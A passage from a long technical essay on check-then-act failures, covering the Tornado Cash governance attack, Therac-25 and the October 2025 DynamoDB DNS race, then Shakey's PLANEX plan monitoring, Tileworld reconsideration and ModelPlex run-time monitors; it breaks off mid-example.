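The attacker took 483,000 TORN. Published estimates of the loss differ mainly because the token's price fell by almost half within a day. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, values the tokens at about $2.17 million, or $4.50 each. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) counts $890,000 from tokens already sold and $160,000 in tokens the attacker still held. OpenZeppelin (2023), a blockchain security company, puts the theft at about $750,000 and the funds at risk at $275 million. The $275 million figure calls for some caution because the pseudonymous security researcher samczsun pointed out that the attacker could not take the deposits in the mixer, apart from one pool on another blockchain. On May 26 the members passed the attacker's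 proposal to return control to them, by 517,000 votes to none.

The original code contained nothing that handed out votes, but members who read it could have found the deletion function. *Be Careful What You Vote For* (2023) quotes samczsun's warning that "proposal logic can lie too". Ronghui Gu, a cofounder of the auditing company CertiK, told Fortune (2023) that independent audits of proposals are necessary, but that auditing every one is expensive and slows down voting. An audit might have flagged the deletion function as suspicious, but it could not have examined the replacement code, which had not been deployed yet.

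Few DAOs seem to have had governance programs whose code could be replaced at the same address. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) examined 16,427 DAOs and found one whose developers could replace the governance program in this way. The count doesn't include individual proposals, which anyone with enough tokens can usually submit, so it doesn't show how many other votes were open to the same attack.

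### Freezing the plan

The edit at Tyler was correct and should have taken full effect, while the edit in the Tornado Cash vote was illegitimate and should have had no effect. Freezing a plan after someone has checked it suits the vote better than radiation treatment, because an operator who notices a mistake needs to be able to correct it.

AECL's emergency measure was nevertheless a freeze on edits. On April 15, 1986, it told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and fix the switch open with electrical tape. To correct an entry, an operator then had to reset the machine and retype the whole prescription. That would have prevented the Tyler accidents, because a correction would have started a new setup instead of altering one in progress. The measure was inconvenient, and the US Food and Drug Administration complained that AECL's letter explained neither the defect nor the danger,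 so hospitals had little reason to put up with it. The final modifications in 1987 allowed the cursor-up key again and required operators to re-enter every parameter before restarting after a dose-related interruption.

A system that freezes a plan after checking it needs a rule for handling later attempts to edit it. In January 1987, AECL reminded users that if an operator typed the beam-on command and then tried to correct the plan with one of the normal editing keys before pressing return, the machine would treat that key as the return key and start the exposure.

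For Tornado Cash, a freeze would have worked if it had started before the members read the code. Ethereum has since introduced something close to one. Under *EIP-6780* (Ethereum Improvement Proposals), in force since March 2024, a program can delete itself only within the transaction that created it. Later attempts transfer the program's money but leave its code in place, so members can now rely on the code at an address staying as they read it. Buterin (2024) explains in *Next steps in the Purge* that a program with code at the start of a block has the same code at the end of it.

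Ethereum's developers made the change because they wanted to move to a new way of storing data, called Verkle trees, not because of the Tornado Cash attack. Removing everything that belongs to a program would be difficult with Verkle trees. The Ethereum Foundation had already commissioned a study of the consequences, Dedaub's *An Impact Study on EIP-4758 & EIP-6780*, which is dated three days after the vote.

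Bylica (2026) explains in *EIP-8246* that an address can still be reused by a later transaction if the program there was created and deleted within one transaction. This doesn't bring back the original attack, because voters can't read a program that disappears within its first transaction. But a DAO should refuse to vote on an address that is still empty.

The freeze created problems for people who had used deletion legitimately. In the public discussion of *EIP-6780*, one team objected that most of its contract functions would stop working and that its users' funds would be locked indefinitely. The team had avoided upgradable programs, and argued that breaking changes like this would encourage other developers to use them.

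### Tying the approval to a version or a hash

A version number like DynamoDB's would have let the operator correct the prescription, unlike a freeze. Suppose the Therac-25's keyboard task had added 1 to the version number at every edit. Datent would have recorded version 7 when it read "x", and Hand would have recorded version 8 when it read "e". If the machine had fired only when both numbers matched the current version, Datent's 7 would have kept the beam off, however fast the operator typed.

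The comparison and the firing would still have to be atomic, but according to *Therac-25 software development and design*, another sidebar to the investigation, this software could not even test and set a shared variable in one indivisible step. The machine would therefore have to ignore the editing keys from the comparison until the beam stopped, while still letting the operator stop the treatment. Using a version number would also require freezing edits, though for much less time than the eight seconds or more it takes to set up a treatment.

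A *content hash* is a short value computed from the contents themselves. With a good hash function, any edit changes the value for practical purposes, and nobody can feasibly construct different contents with the same value. A hash of the prescription would also have caught the change from "x" to "e". If the operator changes "x" to "e" and back, the version number rises by two, but the hash returns to its original value. Accepting that match is safe only if Hand has also gone back to the X-ray position, so the machine would need to compare the hash of the prescription that each task last acted on.

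In the Tornado Cash vote, a version number would have been a much weaker check than a hash. If the proposer's program had reported its own version, the replacement could have reported the same one. If the governance program had kept the number itself, the number would not have changed, because that program took no part in the deletion and replacement. A hash avoids this problem because the governance program can compute it from whatever code is at the address.

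The governance program would need to record the hash when somebody submits the proposal, before members start reading the code. If it waited until voting closed, the attacker could switch the code during the vote. At execution, the program would compute the hash again and, if it matched, run the code in the same transaction. The attacker's replacement would have failed this check. The deletion function would have passed, since it was in the code that the members approved, but it would no longer have helped the attacker.

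### What the hash doesn't cover

A hash covers the text of a plan but not what the text refers to. On Ethereum the usual example is a *proxy*, a program that passes requests on to code at another address. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) describes several designs that keep a program's logic in a separate contract. The owner upgrades such a program by changing the stored address of the logic contract, which leaves the proxy's own code and its hash unchanged. EIP-6780 recommends proxies to developers who used to upgrade by deleting and replacing a program, which moves the change to another contract, where a hash of the original program can't detect it.

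EIP-7702, a newer feature, makes this harder to spot. It lets an ordinary user's account run code from a contract, and the user can later switch to a different contract. In the public discussion of *EIP-7702*, one participant said that developers had so far been able to rely on a code hash to predict behavior, except with proxies, and that the feature introduces "invisible proxies". Another objected that people had long been able to replace code through deletion. The reply was that a reader who knew the code behind the hash could at least see whether it allowed its own replacement. That seems right, and a careful reader could have made the same check before the Tornado Cash vote.

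The Therac-25 prescription depended on outside data in much the same way. It specified a mode and an energy, which Datent used to look up the beam settings in a table. Changing a number in the table would not change a hash of the prescription. The Food and Drug Administration knew of a related problem, in which the machine, given a very low prescribed dose, used a value from a "phantom table" without telling the operator. Users had asked for checksums, which are similar to hashes but simpler, on the data the machine loaded, but Leveson and Turner report that AECL postponed them until after the main repairs.

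The hash could be extended to the table, or to the code behind a proxy and any further code it calls. This works for things that should stay fixed between approval and execution, but not for a turntable that has to move or an account balance that other people legitimately change. Hashing those would block safe actions, just as a version number blocks a payment after a harmless deposit. A hash can also match when the action is unsafe. At Yakima, a hash of the prescription would have matched while the turntable was in the wrong position. Only a check of the turntable's position, still in effect when the beam came on, could have stopped the treatment.

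## The Amazon DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Unlike the Therac-25, the system that Amazon's DynamoDB database relied on numbered its plans, and the programs that carried them out compared the numbers to detect outdated plans. On the night of October 19, 2025, one of these programs made the comparison too early and then replaced a current plan with a much older one. Customers using Amazon's Northern Virginia region, its most popular, could no longer connect to DynamoDB, and the effects on other services lasted into the next afternoon.

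The plans concerned the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns the name of an internet service into the numerical addresses of machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, which spread requests over its servers, and DNS records determine how much traffic each load balancer gets. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program that manage these records. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing load balancers and their shares of the traffic. The Enactors apply the plans by changing records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors do the same work in separate groups of data centers, so that if one fails, the others continue.

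Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team later explained the mechanism in more detail in a conference talk. Kazuya posted a machine-made transcript of the talk, titled *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Parts of it are garbled, but its account of the failure fits Amazon's summary and the notes on the talk that Hochstein, a software engineer, published on the blog Surfing Complexity.

### How the address record became empty

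Customers reach DynamoDB through several *endpoints*, which are names with their own DNS records. One plan covers all the endpoints in a region, and an Enactor applies it to one endpoint at a time. Before it starts, the Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied, but it does not check again between endpoints.

For each endpoint, the Enactor builds a new set of records from the plan, then points an alias to that set. The alias is a record that links the public name to the current set. Old sets stay for a while so that an operator can go back to one. They would eventually use up the space for records, so after applying a plan, an Enactor deletes the sets from much older plans.

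The failure went as follows. The plan numbers are illustrative, and the times are Pacific Daylight Time.

1. Enactor A picks up plan 110, checks that it is newer than plan 109, which is in force, and starts on the endpoints.
2. A repeatedly fails to get the lock it needs to update an endpoint, and waits longer and longer between attempts. Meanwhile, the Planner writes plans 111 to 145.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 145, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and quickly applies it to every endpoint.
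4. B begins its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 145.
5. At about the same time, A gets the lock for DynamoDB's main endpoint in the region and installs plan 110 over plan 145.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 110. At 11:48 PM on October 19, the main endpoint has no addresses left.
7. The Enactors try to install newer plans, and every attempt fails.
8. Engineers restore the records by hand at 2:25 AM on October 20. Customers reconnect over the next 15 minutes, as stored copies of the empty answer expire.

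DynamoDB's own disruption lasted just under three hours. EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, did not fully recover until 1:50 PM, and AWS puts the end of the whole event at 2:20 PM, about fourteen and a half hours after it began. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* mentions customers who reported problems for up to 15 hours.

EC2 took longer to recover, partly because its own checks had expired. Its management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it through a regular check that depends on DynamoDB, so the leases ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, so many servers needed new leases at once that attempts timed out before finishing, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and they had all the leases back at 5:28 AM.

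### Why the automation could not recover

The Enactors were still running after the record became empty. One of them could have kept the outage short by installing plan 146, but a feature meant to speed up recovery prevented this.

Whenever an Enactor changed the main alias, it also set a rollback record to point to the previous plan, so that operators could quickly undo a bad plan. It made both changes in one transaction. After the clean-up deleted plan 110, the rollback record had nothing to point to. The Enactor's code could not handle that case, so it could not install the new plan either. Every Enactor failed this way on every attempt, and many of the engineers' repair tools were useless because they depended on a working Enactor.

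Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that the real root cause must lie here, in code that Amazon hasn't explained. Copying a dead name into the rollback record ought to be harmless, because the main alias would then point to a good plan and the next update would repair the rollback record. The article also notes that an operator who accidentally deleted the active records would have caused the same lasting outage, even without a race between Enactors.

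That seems right about how long the outage lasted. Howard, too, said that Amazon would have recovered very quickly if the Enactors had been able to carry on. But the race emptied the record, and Howard expected that even a brief failure would have been a very large event. The rollback fault also shows the risk of making everything atomic, because the transaction made the urgent replacement of the dead alias wait for a non-urgent update to the rollback record.

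### Why the lock and the transactions did not help

Other AWS services that use this pattern keep their locks in DynamoDB. The DynamoDB team couldn't, because the Enactors have to work when DynamoDB is down, so it stored its lock in Route 53 as a text record containing an expiry time and the name of the Enactor that holds the lock. To update an endpoint, the Enactor sends Route 53 a batch of changes that begins by deleting this record and creating it again with a later expiry time.

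The first step is a conditional write. According to AWS's reference page for the *ChangeResourceRecordSets* command, Route 53 makes either all the changes in a batch or none, and a deletion has to state the record's existing values. If another Enactor has taken the lock, the name in the record no longer matches the one given in the deletion, so the whole batch fails.

Many locks are weaker than this. Kleppmann (2016) describes a program that takes a lock with an expiry time and then stalls, for instance while the system reclaims unused memory, which has sometimes taken minutes. The lock expires and a second program takes it. The first program then resumes and writes its data without detecting that it has lost the lock. Testing the lock just before writing only narrows the window, as with the file checks. Even if a program never stalls, the network can delay its write. In one incident at GitHub,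 the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

Kleppmann's remedy is a *fencing token*, a number that increases each time a program acquires the lock. The program sends the token with every write, and the storage system rejects any write whose token is lower than one it has already processed. If the stalled program has token 33 and its successor has already written with token 34, the late write fails. The Enactors' lock gives similar protection, since Route 53 checks who holds the lock as part of applying the update.

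None of this would have stopped Enactor A, because A held the lock properly when it installed plan 110. A fencing token would not have stopped it either, since A had acquired the lock after B and would have had the higher number. The plan was out of date because A had chosen it before it started waiting for the lock. The storage system could have detected this only if the token had been the plan's own number.

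The transactions also worked as intended. They ensured that an endpoint received all of plan 110 or all of plan 145, never a mixture. But installing plan 110 was justified only if it was newer than the plan in force, and A had checked this outside the transaction. That condition could easily stop being true after the check, because the other Enactors are designed to install newer plans.

Howard's team had considered that an Enactor might briefly install a somewhat older plan, and accepted this because the next update would correct it. They had not considered that an Enactor might install a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it. The system was therefore safe only as long as no Enactor fell too far behind, which is the kind of timing assumption Kleppmann warns against.

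The assumption was weaker than it looked. Howard said that the Enactors normally lost out on the lock about equally often, and that it was very unusual for one to fail several times in a row. But waiting between attempts lengthens the delay caused by a run of failures. Suppose an Enactor doubles its wait after each failure, as many programs do. Six failures in a row then take 63 times as long as the first wait (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). If the Planner writes one plan in the time of that first wait and continues at that rate, the Enactor ends up 63 plans behind. Each endpoint also has its own lock, and A checked its plan only once, so a delay at one endpoint made the check older at every later endpoint.

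Howard noted that most of the new plans came from routine changes in capacity or traffic, which could have waited, and that the race would never have come to light if the Planner had produced fewer plans. Slowing the Planner would make the failure rarer, but an Enactor that fell far enough behind could still cause it.

### Putting the age check inside the update

Suppose instead that an Enactor compares the plan numbers at each endpoint after getting the lock. A gets the lock for the main endpoint, reads that plan 145 is in force, and abandons plan 110. If A loses the lock between reading the number and sending its update, Route 53 rejects the batch. If every program that changes the alias uses the lock, the plan in force cannot change between the comparison and the update.

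The Enactor could also make its update conditional on the alias's current value. Route 53 can check whether a record still has particular values, but not whether one plan is newer than another. So A would read that the alias points to plan 109, confirm that 110 is newer, and send a batch that deletes the alias to 109 and creates one to 110. If the alias points to plan 145 by then, the batch fails, and A must compare the plan numbers again before retrying. If it only rereads the alias and resubmits plan 110, as the banana shop's code would, it will overwrite plan 145. This is a real risk because, according to AWS, an Enactor that runs into delays keeps retrying until it has applied its plan to every endpoint.

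Either method would also make the clean-up safe without changes to the clean-up code. Let v be the number of the plan in force at an endpoint. If plan n can be installed only when n > v, and the check and installation happen in one atomic step, v can never go down. Once B has finished applying plan 145, v is at least 145 at every endpoint and stays so, which makes "v ≥ 145" a stable premise. If B then deletes only plans below, say, 135, it can't delete the plan in force, however slowly it works and whatever the other Enactors do.

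Entropic Thoughts' *AWS DynamoDB Outage Analysis* points out that the clean-up apparently tested only how old a plan was, not whether it was in use, and recommends that Enactors know which plan is active and never delete it. If an Enactor checks this in a separate step before deleting, the same gap remains. B could find that plan 110 is not in use, A could install it, and B could then delete it. In October, the installation and deletion happened at almost the same moment. To close the gap, B would need to send the deletion in a batch that also requires the alias to still point to plan 145.

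The Entropic Thoughts analysis uses a method for finding unsafe actions before an accident, from a handbook by Leveson and Thomas. The analyst estimates that the exercise would take about two hours, excluding the writing, and argues that it would have revealed the faults behind the outage in advance. The analysis identified those faults from public information, but the analyst already knew which part of the system had failed and focused on it.

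A strict rule that plans may only get newer has a drawback, because the older plan is sometimes better. If plan 145 sends traffic to load balancers that don't work, an operator may want to restore plan 120 at once. The existing design allows this with a single change to the alias, but the strict rule would forbid it. Entropic Thoughts describes an automated version of the same problem, in which an Enactor has a good plan but can't install it because the bad plan in force is newer.

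Exempting operators would restore quick rollback, but v could then decrease, and the argument that the clean-up is safe would no longer hold. For example, B might finish applying plan 145, an operator might roll back to plan 120, and B's clean-up might then delete plan 120. The operator would have to stop the clean-up before rolling back, and would probably have to stop the other Enactors too, or one of them would soon replace plan 120 with plan 146.

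Amazon could instead copy the contents of plan 120 into a new plan 146. The numbers would keep rising and the clean-up would remain safe. But an Enactor would have to build a new set of records before changing the alias, and something would have to issue the new number, possibly during an emergency when the Planner isn't working. These drawbacks are acceptable for most services, but they are harder to judge for a system whose designers removed every dependency they could so that it would work in the worst outages.

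### Finding the race with a model checker

Within weeks of the outage, two outsiders used Amazon's summary to reproduce the race. Both used a *model checker*, a program that takes a simplified description of a system and explores every order in which its steps can happen. The user states an invariant, a condition that should always hold, and the checker looks for a sequence of steps that breaks it.

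Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, used Spin to model one Planner and two Enactors. Each Enactor reads the current plan's number, compares its own plan's number with it, applies its plan and cleans up. Spin found a sequence of steps that deletes the DNS records. The faster Enactor applies plan 4 and starts its clean-up, which deletes plans 1 and 2 but keeps plan 3 because it is too recent. The slower Enactor, which has already passed its age check, applies plan 3. The faster one then resumes its clean-up and deletes plan 3. Younas fixed the model by making the relevant statements run as one atomic step.

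Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, started from that model and asked ChatGPT to translate it into TLA+, a language for describing such systems. The translation happened to treat an Enactor's whole job as a single atomic step, and no race appeared. Demirbas then split the job into separate steps for receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Other Enactors could now act between these steps, and the checker found a violation of the invariant that the active plan must never be deleted.

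In the sequence it found, the first Enactor receives a plan and then falls behind. The second Enactor receives a newer plan, applies it and cleans up, but the first Enactor's plan is still too recent to be deleted. The second Enactor then applies another new plan. The first Enactor then applies its old plan, which the second deletes in its next clean-up.

Demirbas calls the root cause a classic time-of-check to time-of-update flaw. As the article describes the model, though, its apply step tests only whether a plan has been deleted, not whether it is newer than the one in force, so there is no age check to go stale. The single-step version is safe because the Enactors take plans from a queue in order and apply each one immediately, so an older plan can never follow a newer one. Demirbas's result is clear evidence that splitting the job into separate steps creates the danger. Younas's model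 is closer to what happened in October because it contains a check that an Enactor passes and then relies on for too long.

Amazon could hardly run an Enactor's whole job as one step, because every other Enactor would have to wait while one worked through all the endpoints, and a single slow endpoint would hold up the entire region. Demirbas notes that splitting the job avoids this blocking. Howard mentioned that a lock could have covered several endpoints, but the team decided against the extra complexity. By the argument about v, it would be enough to combine the age check and each alias change into one step and leave the rest of the job divided.

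Both models leave out the Route 53 lock, the multiple endpoints and the rollback record. Younas acknowledges that the simplifications leave gaps between the model and Amazon's system. The models show that a system like the one in the summary can fail in this way. Howard's account, which drew on the logs and code, is the evidence that Amazon's system failed this way.

### A correct design and a faulty implementation

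Amazon was already using TLA+ on DynamoDB. In an online discussion, *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, Markus Kuppe quoted a 2022 Amazon paper, according to which the team had specified the database's core replication protocol in TLA+ and caught subtle bugs before they reached customers. In response to the suggestion that TLA+ should have prevented the outage, Felipe Oliveira Carvalho pointed out that the race was in the DNS service. Howard confirmed that the team had no formal model of that part.

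Amazon built a formal model after the outage, working from old design documents and code comments with help from Amazon Q, its AI assistant. The model showed that the original design was correct, but the implementation had diverged from it in small details over the years. Surfing Complexity likewise reports that later, incremental changes had introduced the race condition. Howard concluded that a formal model built at the start would not necessarily have prevented the outage.

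A proof of that design would have had its own gap between check and use. The check happens when somebody verifies the design, and the use is every later run of the code. The proof assumes that the code implements the design. Any edit to the code can make that assumption false, and nothing in the proof would show it. The payment agent's proof stopped applying in the same way when the provider added a fee.

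The outage is also harder to blame on poor planning because the design was correct. Hochstein lists five features that contributed to the outage: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback record. Amazon added each one to make the system more reliable or easier to understand, and Hochstein considers all five good decisions.

To find where the code had drifted, the team gave Amazon Q the model and the source code that had been running on the day of the outage, and asked it to find inconsistencies between them. Some were harmless simplifications, such as the model's fixed queue of plans, where the real Planner keeps producing new ones. Others had led to the race. The team corrected the code and repeated the comparison. It had a validated fix by October 22, installed it in a first region by October 24, and had the automation running again in every region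 by October 28.

This kind of comparison is much weaker than a proof that the code follows the model, and Howard stressed that it still needs human judgment. When the team used Amazon Q to search the logs for the start of the failure, it picked out an error at 6:49:33 UTC, which was an effect of the missing records rather than the cause. The trouble had begun at 6:48. But the comparison is quick enough to repeat whenever the code changes, which is seldom true of a full proof. Hochstein hopes that AI will make it much easier to keep models and implementations in agreement.

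## Shakey: re-checking a proved plan at every step

The Enactor in the DynamoDB outage checked its plan once and then relied on the result at every endpoint. The control program of Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, ran a check before each action. It used the proofs that had produced the plan to test whether the conditions for the rest of the plan still held.

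Shakey was a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes, and a large computer controlled it by radio. It worked in a few rooms with plain floors and uniformly painted boxes. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) later described the robot, its environment and its tasks as quite simple by the standards of the time.

### Plans taken from proofs

Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, showed how to get a plan out of a theorem prover. Suppose an object is at b in situation s₁. One axiom states that pushing the object from b to c puts it at c, and another that pushing it from c to d puts it at d. Green's program, QA3, tries to prove that there is a situation s in which the object is at d. It assumes the opposite, looks for a contradiction, and keeps a record of what s has to be. When it finds the contradiction, the record reads

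s = push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s₁)).

Read from the inside out, this is a plan to push from b to c and then from c to d. It has no step that checks whether the first push worked.

Green also considered an action with an uncertain result. Suppose action i takes a robot to either b or c, and the robot can reach its goal from b by action j or from c by action k. QA3 can prove that the goal is reachable, but its answer is "i then j, or i then k", which doesn't specify whether j or k should follow i. Green added axioms for a test of the current location, and the plan became "do i, then do j if at b and k otherwise". This moves one check from planning to execution, but only for uncertainty already written into the axioms.

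The method was also slow. Raphael (1970) pointed out in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables* that the prover had to re-establish every unchanged fact about the world after each action, however irrelevant. Shakey's planner, STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971, avoided this by building in the frame assumption that an action changes only the facts listed in its description. Each description had a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. For example, going through a door from room 1 to room 2 requires that the robot is in room 1 and the door connects the rooms. The action deletes "the robot is in room 1" and adds "the robot is in room 2".

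The theorem prover then only has to reason about one situation at a time. If it can't prove the goal, STRIPS looks for an action whose added facts would let the proof continue, then tries to prove that action's precondition. A finished plan comes with proofs of the goal and of every action's precondition, along with a record of the facts used in each proof.

### What the rest of the plan needs

PLANEX, the program that carried out the plans, used those facts to decide what to check. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) gives the rule for finding the facts, working backward from the goal. Before each action, its own preconditions must hold, along with any conditions that later steps need and this action won't supply.

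Suppose the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and the door between them is open. The task is to bring the box to room 1, and the plan is to go to room 2, go to the box, and push it into room 1. Leaving out permanent facts, such as which rooms the door connects, the rule gives:

| Steps still to do | What must be true now |
|---|---|
| Go to room 2, go to the box, push it | Robot in room 1, box in room 2, door open |
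| Go to the box, push it | Robot in room 2, box in room 2, door open |
| Push it | Robot in room 2 and next to the box, door open |
| None | Box in room 1 |

The robot can go to the box without an open door, but the second row includes the door because the later push requires it to be open. So if the robot detects that the door has closed behind it, PLANEX can call for a new plan before the robot crosses the room to fetch a box it can't deliver. The rows omit facts that can change without affecting the plan, such as the robot's exact position in room 2 and the contents of every other room, so PLANEX ignores them.

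Fikes calls each set of conditions a *kernel*. If a kernel is true in the robot's environment, and the actions have their described effects, the remaining steps will complete the task.

"Door open" appears in three of the four kernels. To avoid proving it three times, PLANEX stores the conditions in a *triangle table*. Each row lists the conditions one action needs, and each column lists the conditions one action supplies, with an extra column for facts that were true at the start. For example, "robot in room 2" goes in the row for pushing the box and the column for going to room 2. The table is triangular because an action can supply conditions only for later actions. The kernel for any remaining part of the plan is the rectangle formed by the rows from that point on and the columns for everything before it. When PLANEX finds that a condition is false, it can rule out every kernel that contains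 it.

### Repeat, skip or replan

After each action, PLANEX looks for a true kernel, starting with the goal and working back toward the beginning of the plan. If the goal is true, it stops. Otherwise it carries out the next action for the first true kernel it finds. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

In the example, suppose the robot sets off for the box but stops short. It isn't next to the box, so the kernel for pushing is false. The kernel above it in the table is still true, so PLANEX sends the robot to the box again. If the robot happens to come through the door right next to the box, the kernel for pushing is already true and PLANEX skips a step. If somebody has already moved the box to room 1 and the robot's model shows this, PLANEX stops. If the door has closed while the robot is in room 2 with the box, no kernel is true, so STRIPS has to find a new plan.

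In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) considered making a new plan after every action but rejected this as too slow. In their tests, plans of four to seven actions took about 3 to 14 minutes to prepare when the system couldn't reuse earlier plans.

Even when PLANEX had to call STRIPS, it gave STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, since reaching any of them would let the robot resume the old plan. This often took only one or two extra actions.

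Fikes and colleagues also made the stored plan more flexible by replacing particular rooms, doors and boxes with variables. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes an experiment in which Shakey had to pass through a middle room to reach a third. The experimenters put a box in front of the door between those two rooms and did not add it to the robot's model. Shakey's vision program detected the box, and PLANEX found that the same general plan would work with a different middle room and different doors. The robot took the detour without needing a new plan from STRIPS.

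### Errors in the record and changes during an action

A kernel's guarantee is about the robot's environment, but PLANEX tests the robot's model of that environment, which is a set of statements in the computer. A false statement in the model can therefore pass the test every time.

Fikes works through a scenario in which this happens repeatedly. The robot has to push three boxes together. According to the model, the first two boxes are apart and the door to the room with the third box is open. In fact, the first two are already together, the door is closed, and there is an extra box that isn't in the model.

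The robot sets off for the first box, bumps into the extra one, backs away and photographs it. PLANEX finds that the same kernel is still true and repeats the action. This time the robot reaches the first box's location in the model and finds nothing there. It takes another picture and corrects the model, which now shows the first two boxes together, so PLANEX skips the push. PLANEX then sends the robot to go through the door. "Door open" has passed every test so far, but the robot finds the door closed when it arrives, and STRIPS has to plan a route through another room.

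All three of PLANEX's responses work in this scenario, but the robot finds each error by acting on it. Nilsson accepts this as normal, since wrong information usually leads to an inappropriate action, which often exposes the error. That is reasonable when the robot bumps into a box, but it would not have helped at Tyler, where the first sign of the wrong beam setting was the patient's injury.

Shakey had one way to detect that its model had become unreliable before anything went wrong. The model included an estimate of the error in the robot's position, and this estimate grew with every movement. When it passed a set tolerance, the robot photographed a landmark, such as a doorjamb, and corrected its position. But the estimate depended only on the robot's own movements, so it did not account for changes made by anyone else. The robot used its camera to check for a clear path only in rooms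 whose contents the model listed as unknown. If somebody put a box in any other room, the robot would probably detect it only by touching it.

A change during an action is a separate problem because PLANEX searches the table only when an action ends. If the door closes while the robot is crossing room 2, PLANEX can't respond until the robot reaches the box, even if the model is corrected at once. There is also still the usual gap between the test and the start of the action.

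Simple reflexes covered part of this gap by stopping the robot if a touch sensor met an obstacle or the push bar lost contact with a box. These tests ran during movement, somewhat like the later monitors for continuous motion, but they checked only contact. The pushing routine had to override some of them, because pushing a box means touching it. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) later proposed developing the tables into a robot programming language that would support asynchronous and concurrent actions.

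PLANEX also relied on its action descriptions being accurate. If the routine for going to a box always stops a foot short, the same kernel is true after every attempt, so PLANEX keeps choosing the same action. Shakey's lower-level routines could also fail repeatedly, and Nilsson reports that they normally gave up after trying an action three times. Fikes and colleagues suggested that a system might notice an action's repeated failure and correct the action's description, but they offered no algorithm.

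### How often to reconsider

PLANEX could test a plan at every step because testing took much less computation than planning. Deciding how often to check is harder if an agent has to plan again to find out whether its current plan is still the best one. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) measured this tradeoff in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*.

Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and later vanish. The agent scores points by reaching a hole in time, and its *effectiveness* is its score divided by the total it could have scored. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long the agent took to plan. The world kept changing while the agent planned. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* one reconsidered after every step.

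All the agents became less effective as the world changed faster. The bold agent did better than the cautious one when the world changed slowly, because the cautious agent kept replanning and arriving at the plan it already had. The cautious agent did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time, because it gave up on holes that had vanished and noticed new ones. When planning took a long time, the bold agent did better.

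A calculation with invented numbers gives the same pattern. Suppose every hole is ten moves away and vanishes at random after an average of L moves' time, and a plan takes as long as p moves. The bold agent spends T = 10 + p on each attempt and succeeds with probability e^(−T/L), so each hole it reaches costs an average of T·e^(T/L). The cautious agent plans before every move, so each step takes c = 1 + p, but it switches to another hole as soon as it finds that its target has gone. Its average cost per hole is c(e^(10c/L) − 1)/(1 − e^(−c/L)). Measured in moves, the results are:

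| Planning time | Agent | L = 100 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Bold | 11.2 | 27.7 |
| 0.1 | Cautious | 11.7 | 21.2 |
| 2 | Bold | 13.5 | 39.8 |
| 2 | Cautious | 35.5 | 221 |

The cautious agent beats the bold agent only when planning is quick and holes vanish quickly. When planning is slow, its checks lengthen the gap between planning and acting that they are meant to protect. It then takes 30 moves' time to get to a hole that the bold agent reaches in 12, and most of the short-lived holes have gone by then.

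The agent can avoid most of this loss by separating the test from the planning. Suppose it checks before each move whether its target still exists, which takes negligible time, and plans again only if the target has gone. With p = 2, it averages 12.8 moves per hole for long-lived holes and 24.7 for short-lived ones, fewer than either of the other agents. This is close to how PLANEX worked. Kinny and Georgeff also found that it helped to reconsider in response to particular events, such as the disappearance of the target. But an agent following such a rule reacts only to the events its designer chose, so it may miss a better hole that opens nearby.

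Kinny and Georgeff fixed each agent's policy in advance. Later researchers let the agent choose when to reconsider, so that a designer doesn't need to know beforehand how fast the world will change. Ideally, an agent would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its plan, but it can't determine this for certain without reconsidering. It therefore has to make a quicker estimate of how much it is likely to gain from a new plan, and compare that with how much it would lose from the delay.

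Such an estimate, like the formula for random changes, is unreliable when an attacker times the change. The consequences of a mistake also vary by action. In Tileworld, a wasted trip loses some time and a few points, so an occasional mistake is acceptable if it allows fewer checks. Before a payment or a radiation dose, one more check may be worthwhile even if the previous thousand found nothing.

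## ModelPlex: run-time monitors derived from a safety proof

PLANEX checked Shakey's plan only between actions. When a machine controls something that changes continuously, such as a car's speed or the level in a tank, most of the danger lies between checks. Engineers can prove that a controller stays safe throughout those intervals. But the proof is about equations describing the car or tank, and it may predate the run by years. A sticking valve or a wet road can later make those equations wrong.

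*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016; extended from a 2014 conference paper) shows how to derive a *run-time monitor* from a proved model. The monitor is a program that tests during execution whether the proof's premises still hold. Engineers already wrote such tests by hand, but had no guarantee that they covered every assumption in the proof. Mitsch and Platzer wanted to know exactly what a monitor must test to ensure that, when the test passes, the proof applies to what the machine is doing now.

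### A claim about every run

Their running example is a water tank. Suppose the tank must never hold more than 10 liters, and a controller reads the level and sets the flow at least once every 2 seconds. Let x be the level, f the flow in liters per second (negative when the tank drains), and t a stopwatch. One cycle of the model is:

1. Choose any flow f with −1 ≤ f ≤ (10 − x)/2.
2. Set t to 0.
3. Let the level change at the rate f for any length of time up to 2 seconds, without falling below 0.

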